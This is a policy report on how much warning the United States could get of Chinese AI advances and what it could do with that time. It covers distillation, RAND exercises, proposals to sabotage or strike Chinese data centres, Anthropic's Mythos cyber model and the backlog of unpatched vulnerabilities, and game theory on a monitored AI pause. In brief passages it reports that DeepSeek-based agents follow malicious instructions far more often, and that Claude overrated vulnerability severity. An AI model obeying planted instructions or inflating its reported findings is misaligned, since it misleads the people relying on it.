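Gan's constant-speed formulas give an idea of how much time slowing diffusion could buy. In the example used earlier, China trails by six months and would need twelve to catch up with a leader that halted. Suppose distillation accounts for half of all diffusion and American companies stop a third of that distillation, so that diffusion falls by a sixth. The catch-up time rises at once to about 13 months. If the United States carries on at full speed, the gap grows over the next couple of years towards 7.2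 months, and the catch-up time towards 14.5. These gains are modest, but an extra month would be enough for a response that would otherwise arrive a few weeks late.

The gain may be smaller in practice. An advisory can tell companies what to look for, but they still have to find customers who use proxies to hide. Kratsios also said that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). If so, some Chinese models are further behind than their benchmark scores suggest, and stopping distillation would add less real time than the calculation implies. Another reason he gave for acting is that copying lets foreign developers strip out the original's safeguards, which would matter even if the lead stayed the same.

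The agencies acted late. By their own account, the copying had been going on for well over a year before Kratsios's memo, and another four and a half months passed before the advisory. Public accusations can also hinder diplomacy. Axios wrote in April that the memo could complicate Trump's visit to Beijing, though the two leaders still agreed on their AI channel there.

### What officials recommend when told they have a year

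The research organisation RAND has tested how officials and experts might react to a warning about China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the President on a fictional crisis. Someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion.

In the first turn, participants received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) within 12 months. AGI usually means AI that can match people at a very wide range of tasks. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support because it had crossed a threshold that it claimed was AGI.

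Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who put safety first were more willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing.

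Participants therefore couldn't tell how long the United States had from the 12 months in the intelligence reports alone. They also had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was technically credible and whether being first would matter for long. They wanted the government to be able to answer both questions quickly.

Participants often called for capital investment and looser energy regulation, but these suit a deadline of a few months badly, because a new power station or data centre can easily take more than a year to build. They also suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. This could happen much sooner, though it would give foreign spies another reason to break into those companies.

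All six runs used the same scenario, so they can't show how advice changes when the notice is three months instead of twelve. People who already favoured aggressive measures may also have been quicker to conclude that time was short. Still, the link between perceived urgency and skipped procedures is worrying, because an exaggerated warning could lead officials to drop the checks that would have exposed the exaggeration.

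### Preparing before the warning

In a second RAND exercise, participants dealt with a crisis already under way. They thought success would depend heavily on preparation, and they wanted fast analysis of AI and cyber incidents, sturdier critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*).

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers (November 2025), proposes much the same for the federal government. It argues that waiting for clear evidence fails for many AI risks because safeguards take time to develop. It recommends writing contingency plans for particular scenarios so that officials can act faster, and planning for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case companies stop cooperating voluntarily. The paper is mainly about the danger from advanced AI in general,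 including American models, so these plans would be useful even if China's progress never came as a surprise.

A contingency plan lets a government do some of the work of responding before a warning arrives. If lawyers have already drafted an export rule and engineers have agreed which chips it should cover, a response that would have taken three months might take one. But officials can lose the time they saved if they then argue over whether to activate the plan. Wasil and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on the events that would activate it, and holding regular drills to see whether it works. The drills can be small. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in a simulated cyber crisis.

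IFP wants the warning to come sooner. It proposes that the CIA, the NSA and the FBI combine their work on Chinese technology in a single organisation, with shared offices, leadership and computer systems. The agencies would collect intelligence on laboratory executives, research leaders, regulators and chip companies. Analysts would see the raw material from human sources and intercepted communications, and would hire outside AI specialists to help interpret it. They would also warn senior leaders when Chinese AI development poses an imminent risk, when someone is getting round export controls, and when a Chinese developer breaks its safety commitments.

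This could speed up both detection and assessment, and it might supply the evidence about secret Chinese models that a slowdown would need. But giving more analysts access to raw intelligence makes leaks more likely, and the agencies could lose the source behind the warning if it leaked.

Policymakers also have to listen to the analysts. IFP proposes expanding CAISI to 184 staff, with a budget of at least $84 million a year, placing some of the staff inside American AI companies, and giving CAISI a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet. The direct line would address Grabo's complaint about warnings that never reach the policymaker, provided the official trusts CAISI.

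*Superpowers and AGI* recommends tracking the inputs to AGI, such as computing power, together with thresholds in what frontier systems can do. CNAS acknowledges that AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight, in which case there would be no single date to watch for. Thresholds for specific abilities are more practical. For example, testers don't need to know how many months China is behind to find out whether a Chinese model can run a cyberattack on its own.

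Remler prefers this approach over measuring the gap. He argues that rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He is probably right about defence against a particular capability, but a government deciding how long its companies can safely slow down still needs an estimate of the gap.

### Copying, sabotage and strikes

CNAS also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft would matter most for a system that China kept hidden, because anyone could download published weights, and American companies could try to distil a model if the developer sold access to it. To steal a hidden system, an intelligence agency would need access to the developer's computers or staff, and would probably have to start developing that access long before the warning came.

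A stolen system would have the same weaknesses as the original. Remler cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. A government that had just learned it was behind might be tempted to use the copy before testing it properly. Stealing Chinese AI would also weaken the American case against Chinese distillation.

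The think tank's most disputed recommendation is an exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington should step in to keep China from building AGI. The options in the full study include sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack and, last, missile and bomb attacks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the study's lead author, Jacob Stokes, as calling the last option the most dangerous. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

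Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* says that force against civilian infrastructure is indistinguishable from terrorism, notes that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and accuses Stokes of keeping the most dangerous option politically viable. Global Times is a Chinese state outlet defending its own side, but the risk of nuclear war is real. TechRadar asks how the United States would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be equally entitled to bomb American data centres.

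The threshold for acting on a warning is high for a strike. Suppose a strike had a one-in-five chance of starting a war as bad as the loss it was meant to prevent. The expected harm from striking, *C*, is then a fifth of the loss, *L*. If the strike would avert half of that loss, the warning would need to be more than 40 percent likely to be true. If China had copied the model to other sites and the strike averted only a fifth of the loss, a strike on a warning certain to be true would just break even. A war between nuclear powers could also be far worse than the loss from a rival's AGI, which would raise the threshold further.

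The case for striking early is even weaker if one accepts CNAS's own view that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would first have to turn AGI into wealth, military power or influence, which would give others time to respond. An exercise is much easier to justify than a strike, and might well persuade the officials who take part that none of the violent options would work.

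### Doing without accurate warning

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for RAND, proposes a strategy that depends much less on knowing what China is doing. The United States would make its AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, and develop ways to counter AI-enabled military threats. The aim is to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes and to leave leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

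The strategy draws on the Cold War. A country whose nuclear forces can survive a surprise attack and retaliate does not need to launch missiles on a radar warning alone. A president who knew that his submarines would survive could wait to find out whether an alarm was false. Similarly, a country with well-defended networks and reliable backups has less reason to panic over a rumour about a Chinese laboratory.

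Resilience is useful even if the warning is late, wrong or missing, and the same defences can help against criminals and accidents. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries that cope better with AI accidents could gradually build a decisive competitive advantage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

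Preparing to withstand a rival's lead could also make the race safer. If the United States could withstand a Chinese lead without serious harm, its enmity, as *Racing to the Precipice* defines it, would fall, and China's might too if it could withstand an American lead. In the paper's model, with a lead of 0.4, lowering enmity from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 50 to 20 percent. Protection against one's own accidents could have the opposite effect, because it makes taking risks less harmful to oneself.

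The strategy has two weak points. First, Frelinger and Mueller want to counter military capabilities that are changing fast, and nobody can design a countermeasure without some idea of what it must stop. Second, resilience takes time to build, and a government may not finish strengthening its power grid and hospitals in time. Gizmodo reports that in June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was transforming cyber risk and that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

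### When warning and preparation need each other

Preparation can make a warning more or less valuable. Plans make it more valuable because they help a government respond in time but need a warning to trigger them. Resilience reduces the damage whether or not anyone responds, so it leaves less damage for a warning to help prevent.

The example from the start of the report shows both effects. A rival's advance would cause a loss of $20 billion, a response costs $2 billion, and the government puts the chance of the advance at 20 percent. Without plans, the response comes so late that it averts only 5 percent of the loss, compared with 40 percent when plans are in place. Resilience halves the loss. The table leaves out the cost of preparation.

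| Preparation | Expected cost without better information | Expected cost with certain warning | Value of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | Nothing |
| Plans | $4.0 billion | $2.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Resilience | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | Nothing |
| Both | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion |

In this case, plans and a certain warning together save $1.2 billion, but either alone saves nothing. The government wouldn't use its plans if the warning were only 20 percent certain, and without plans it couldn't respond in time even to a certain warning. Resilience saves $2 billion without any warning, but once it is in place, adding plans and certainty saves only another $0.4 billion.

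Resilience looks better in this example partly because the example leaves out what it costs. Halving the damage from every possible advance would be very expensive, while a set of draft rules and a yearly drill cost very little. A government therefore has to decide which threats to stay ready for all the time and which to respond to after a warning. If it expects six months' notice, it can wait for the warning before testing a rival's model, licensing chip exports or opening talks. It has to start protecting model weights, developing new weapons and passing legislation earlier, because past efforts of those kinds have taken well over a year.

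## Did early notice of new cyber capabilities help defenders in 2026?

The first developer to reach a new capability learns roughly what its rivals will soon be able to do. It can test its own model, so it needs no spies and the detection delay is close to zero. Anthropic was in this position in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company said was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April it announced the model, kept it from the public, and gave it to selected defenders so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

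Anthropic itself had some warning. Washington Technology's *World needs to 'get ready' for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) cites co-founder Jack Clark as saying that existing models were already heading towards cyber work. The company therefore expected its next very large model to have cyber skills without anyone having to elicit them.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, and a *patch* repairs it. An early start in finding vulnerabilities helps defenders only if someone writes the patches and users install them before attackers find the same flaws.

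### Who got the model, and when

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model and could use it to search their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

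The first group left out many potential targets. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. It acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that power, water, healthcare and communications had not been well represented before. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

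An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) raised concerns about small firms and poorly funded sectors for this reason. They benefit when Microsoft or Apple patches a product they use, but those patches do little for a water company that runs old control software from a small supplier.

Access also depended on the US government. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company shut off access to them for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The shutdown kept the models from defenders as well as attackers. On 6 October, six months after the announcement, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals to three levels of access, and any security team could apply.

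### How long the lead lasted

Clark expected other companies to have similar systems "in a few months", and Chinese open-weight models to follow a year to a year and a half later. Three weeks after Clark's forecast, at an event for financial firms on 5 May, Amodei put Chinese models only six to 12 months behind Anthropic's. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* reports that he thought defenders had roughly that long to fix the flaws. He estimated that the other big American laboratories were perhaps one to three months behind (Newsquawk's *Anthropic CEO says revenue grew '80x' in Q1 on an annualized basis*).

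Government officials tended to give shorter estimates of how far China and open models were behind. The Miami Herald reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, put the American lead at three to six months. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quotes a similar estimate for open-source models from Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute.

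| Speaker | Date | Other American companies | China or open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 13 April | A few months | A year to a year and a half later |
| Bessent | 14 April | No figure | 3 to 6 months, for AI in general |
| Amodei | 5 May | 1 to 3 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Strait | 4 June | No figure | 5 to 7 months, for open-source models |

Amodei estimated how far Chinese models lagged, but defenders had less time than that because part of the lag had already passed when he spoke. Anthropic's partners had started using Mythos Preview several weeks before 7 April, and he spoke four weeks after that date. If Chinese models were six months behind, defenders probably had about four months left.

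The American part of the forecasts was right, if anything a little slow. The best public evidence comes from AISI's simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

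In results the institute published on 13 May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10, the same as Mythos Preview in April. On this test, OpenAI took about five weeks to catch up with the model Anthropic had announced, and Anthropic had improved its model in the meantime. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models closely, since two models that each succeed half the time would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results apply best to small, poorly protected networks.

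Chinese open-weight models took longer. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models from before Mythos Preview. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between 7 August and 7 November 2026. Amodei's range, counted from Mythos Preview's announcement, runs from October 2026 to April 2027, and Clark's forecast now looks too long.

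On 23 July, the British and American institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the frontier in cyberattack. It is unclear whether a Chinese open-weight model has since reached the level of Mythos Preview. The tests also don't cover models that Chinese developers or the Chinese military might be keeping private. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that they may have some very good ones.

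It matters to defenders whether an American or a Chinese rival catches up. OpenAI can block dangerous requests, close the accounts behind them, and give its model to defenders, as Anthropic did. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up this control. GPT-5.5 therefore ended Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival but used up only part of the time defenders had to prepare. They can still lose the rest early if someone steals a closed model's weights or its safeguards fail.

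### The June warning

The heads of the cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued their joint warning on 22 June, 76 days after Anthropic's announcement. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and says AI is shortening the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it. It asks company boards to patch faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, deal with software that no longer receives updates, tighten access and rehearse for a breach.

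The agencies admitted that none of this advice was new. CyberScoop took the statement to mean that the public would have such models within the year, but the agencies said only "months" and named no capability to watch for. With that warning, a hospital can start patching faster, but it will struggle to decide whether to replace a scanner's outdated computer by September or in next year's budget.

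If an open-weight equivalent arrived when the institute's July estimate implies, a hospital that first heard of the problem on 22 June had between 46 and 138 days to prepare before then. A hospital that had read Anthropic's announcement, or the institute's advice in April, had more time.

Officials told Axios that China and Japan had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies anticipated. Axios doesn't name the officials or report what the agencies had anticipated, so outsiders can't tell how large the error was. The evidence for Japan is thin. The company Sakana AI claims that its product reaches the level of Mythos, but the product switches between other developers' public models, so its performance partly reflects American progress.

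But the British institute's published forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. The institute measures the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, based on how long they would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for cyber tasks, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* recounts. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* leaves open whether this was a single jump or a new pace.

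Part of the delay in responding came after the warning. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and confusion in the industry about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

### Found, reported and patched

Vulnerabilities proved easier to find than to deal with. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, and several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic wrote then that progress depended on how quickly people could verify, report and patch what AI had found.

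Anthropic publishes vulnerability counts for open-source software, where it reports vulnerabilities to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) contains the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported vulnerabilities | 281 | 680 |
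| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Vulnerabilities patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates Anthropic sent more than six reports for every patch that came back. The dashboard showed 421 patches in late August, so maintainers were finishing just over three a day both before and after that. At this rate they would need nearly four years to work through the remaining 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic found nothing more.

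Some of the 5,087 reports will need no patch. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review. The patch count can also miss patches that maintainers release quietly.

The delay begins before a maintainer hears of a problem. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate findings. They and Anthropic had not yet had time to report many vulnerabilities they had confirmed. Maintainers were overloaded too, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

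In May, Anthropic reported that serious vulnerabilities took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is probably too low, because it can include only vulnerabilities already patched, and most of the reports were still recent. Even if all 629 patches completed by November were for the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39 percent of those after more than five months. The real share could be higher if many of the 1,596 were duplicates, which Anthropic stopped counting in November (Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026)).

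### Repair time against catch-up time

The software industry's convention is to wait 90 days before publishing a vulnerability, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Suppose users need those 45 days to install a patch. For each end of the range implied by the July estimate, the table shows the latest date on which Anthropic could have reported a vulnerability and still had users protected before an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview arrived.

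| Time to write the patch | Equivalent arrives on 7 August | Equivalent arrives on 7 November |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Report by 9 June | Report by 9 September |
| 90 days | Report by 25 March | Report by 25 June |

If maintainers take the full 90 days and China's equivalent model arrives early, the deadline for reporting vulnerabilities falls before the date Anthropic announced its model. More than two-thirds of the 5,087 reports went out after 22 May, so many probably missed at least the earlier deadlines. For most of the open-source vulnerabilities Anthropic found, the bottleneck in reviewing and patching mattered more than whether China was six or eight months behind. At the maintainers' pace, another month's lead would have produced about a hundred more patches.

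Companies that repaired their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. A release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches. Both companies employed engineers who knew the code and could release updates themselves. The early notice clearly helped them, since they used it to finish repairs within weeks.

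Defenders might not have needed Mythos Preview for all of this work. Anthropic acknowledges that public models can already find many vulnerabilities. Its business customers used one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 in three weeks, more than twenty times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by then. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). He also objects that Anthropic expects people to trust figures it won't explain in detail. If he is right about the model, the announcement may have helped mainly by persuading managers to pay for repairs they could have started earlier.

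Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its own public record of findings after almost five months. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. He found only 202 fixes in the record when the dashboard showed 421. He also found that Claude had overestimated the danger. Among the vulnerabilities that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. The backlog is therefore less alarming than its size suggests, though even half of several thousand is still many serious vulnerabilities in widely used software.

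### What would show that defenders gained

Patch counts don't measure how many attacks the notice prevented. A patch protects nobody until users install it, and Anthropic's dashboard does not track installation. Before it is installed, a patch can help attackers by drawing their attention to the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview can build a working attack from a newly disclosed vulnerability in hours, when this used to take weeks. Once attackers have a similar model, organisations that install updates monthly will be exposed for most of the month.

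The most useful missing figures are the number of vulnerabilities found through Glasswing that attackers later exploited, and the number of those attacks that came before the victim could have installed a patch. Comparing break-ins at organisations with early access and similar organisations without it would also help, although those with early access were unusually well defended to begin with. To measure how much time defenders had, the institute would need to test each new open-weight model on its 32-step attack and publish the date when one first completes it.

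The number of remaining vulnerabilities also matters. Amodei argued in May that "there's only so many bugs to find". If he is right, a few months of hard work could leave defenders permanently better off. If software instead contains so many vulnerabilities that a rival's model would mostly find different ones, patching Anthropic's list protects much less. Mozilla could test this by searching the repaired Firefox again with an equally strong model from another company. Garrity counted 18 vulnerabilities that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is a little evidence that different searchers find the same ones.

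## Can warning hold an agreement or a threat together?

Warning can do some good even if nobody ever has to give it, because a government that expects its rival to discover a secret advance and respond in time may decide not to start one. When Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later directed the government's arms control agency, wrote *After Detection—What?* (1961), the disarmament debate was largely about how to detect violations. He argued that detection was not enough and that people paid too little attention to the response. He wrote that "what counts are the political and military consequences" (reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009), because these alone decide whether the violator gains in the end.

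Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, considered four consequences a violator might face: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. Even restoration, which adds no further penalty, can deter a violator that would lose the benefits it was getting from the agreement.

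No such response followed when Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles in the 1930s. In March 1935 Hitler publicly announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription, both of which violated the treaty, so other countries didn't need spies to find out. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35 percent as large as its own, well above the treaty's limits. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) still called that question the fundamental one about compliance.

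### Timely warning in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear officials had to decide how early a warning must come to be useful. A country can legally run reactors, extract plutonium from the spent fuel and store it, leaving only the last steps to a bomb. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter described this problem in his 1976 article "Spreading the Bomb Without Quite Breaking the Rules".

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, officials who decide whether another country may extract plutonium from American-supplied fuel must generally give foremost consideration to "timely warning". They ask whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. The standard proved flexible because officials could also weigh other factors. In 1988 the United States gave Japan consent for 30 years of reprocessing, although a country with separated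 plutonium could make a bomb within weeks.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, quantified the same idea. It estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, and sets a goal for how soon its inspectors should detect that a bomb's worth is missing.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | IAEA's detection goal |
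|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds such as oxide | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

In the first two rows, a country could finish the parts before the inspectors were due to notice. In the other two, the goal equals the longest estimate, so inspectors who only just met the goal would leave no time for a response. The goals are a sensible way to organise inspections, and fear of early detection may deter some governments. But they don't meet the American standard of warning "well in advance".

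Early detection doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Negotiators then secured a freeze on its plutonium programme that held for about eight years, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the finding.

### The year that the Iran deal bought

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed around response time. *Breakout time* is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. Before the deal, American officials estimated this at two to three months, and they wanted it to be at least a year for the deal's first ten years. To meet that goal, Iran cut its working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 5,000, and its stock of low-enriched uranium from roughly ten tonnes to 300 kilograms.

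The year had to cover everything from the start of a dash for a bomb to an effective response. If Iran disputed access to a suspect site, the deal's procedure for letting inspectors in could take up to 24 days, and the procedure for restoring United Nations sanctions about 65. Together they could take about three months, leaving nine to confirm the finding, persuade allies, put pressure on Iran and, if all that failed, use force. Iran would also have needed more time to build a weapon from the uranium.

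When the United States left the deal in May 2018, inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits. From mid-2019 Iran went over the limits one after another, usually announcing each step. In 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put breakout time at about 12 days.

Iran used up the year of warning gradually and openly. No single step seemed worth a war, and Washington had little else left to threaten because it had already restored its sanctions. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, almost six years after the first breaches. Inspectors then lost track of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

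The deal was meant to prevent a sudden dash, and nobody attempted one while the year lasted. But it provided no good way to respond to a slow, open breach after one party had walked out. An AI pause could end the same way, with a country declaring a slightly larger training run every few months.

### How Gan's agreement game works

Gan asks whether two countries would both accept a pause on frontier AI and then keep to it. Both stop capability research for 36 months but continue safety research. As in Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need twelve to catch a leader that stands still. Each country ends up with one of four payoffs:

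| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. So both advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both held back.

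Now suppose the two countries pay for monitoring. If one of them cheats, inspectors find out at an average rate of *m* findings a month. A finding helps only if it comes within the response window, *w*, which is catch-up time less implementation delay. The chance that no finding comes in time is e^(−*mw*). A cheat who escapes notice gets 3.2. If a finding comes in time, the other country restarts its research and both end up racing, which gives the cheat 1.0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

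e^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

Taking logarithms turns this into

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

The number *ξ* measures the temptation to break out, which rises with the prize for a successful breakout and falls as the agreement becomes more valuable. With a window of twelve months, *m* has to be at least 0.032, so inspectors would have to catch a country that kept cheating within about 31 months on average.

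Each country also has to prefer a monitored pause to racing. In the example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and pausing instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The lowest *m* that deters cheating equals this limit when the window is 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than pausing raises it.

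The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. In this example, cooperation can be sustained only until month 18.9. Comparing the two countries' best models would show no change during that time. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, has a verified pause of five years, more than three times as long.

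An agreement can last much longer if the leader can restart quickly. The table assumes that the leader can restart at once. If restarting takes one month, the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it takes two months, to month 10.9, so each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the last supportable date is month 10.9.

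Gan also suggests requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors verifying it. This would make the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both. In the example, it extends cooperation to month 25.5. It does not change how fast the follower could catch up.

### A deterrent that would usually fail if tested

At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors have only about a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. That is enough to deter because, compared with keeping the agreement, a breakout gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is discovered. But if a government tried anyway, through bad judgement or because it valued winning more than Gan assumes, it would succeed about 68 percent of the time.

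In the example, monitoring good enough to stop most breakout attempts would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement. To hold a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings a month, six times the minimum. This would cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, a breakout would succeed slightly more than half the time.

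Gan chose the payoffs without evidence, and the result is sensitive to them. In the game, a race between the two countries carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, but in Gan's simulation of the same race the risk is 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in disaster. The follower can predict this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk of catastrophe in a race, so the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4.

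In a less dangerous race, where the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the leader would certainly restart, but avoiding a race is worth less to both countries. At the original cost of monitoring, they would have reason to cooperate for about three days.

The limit also depends on how the two countries would split control in a contested race. Gan assumes an equal split. If the leader could expect 55 percent, the follower would gain less from a race but also less from an agreement that preserves the same shares, so it would be more tempted to break out. The limit would then fall to month 10.8, or to month 2.9 if the leader could expect 60 percent.

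Inspectors in the game never make mistakes, but real ones would, and a rough calculation with Gan's payoffs suggests how much this matters. Suppose a rival that keeps the agreement sets off a false finding once in ten years on average, and the leader puts the chance that its rival is cheating at 5 percent. A finding that arrives in the first year is then only about 15 percent likely to be true. If the leader restarts, it gains 0.4 if the rival is cheating, but loses 1.5 if the rival isn't and the agreement collapses into a race. The leader should therefore restart only if it is at least 79 percent sure that the rival is cheating.

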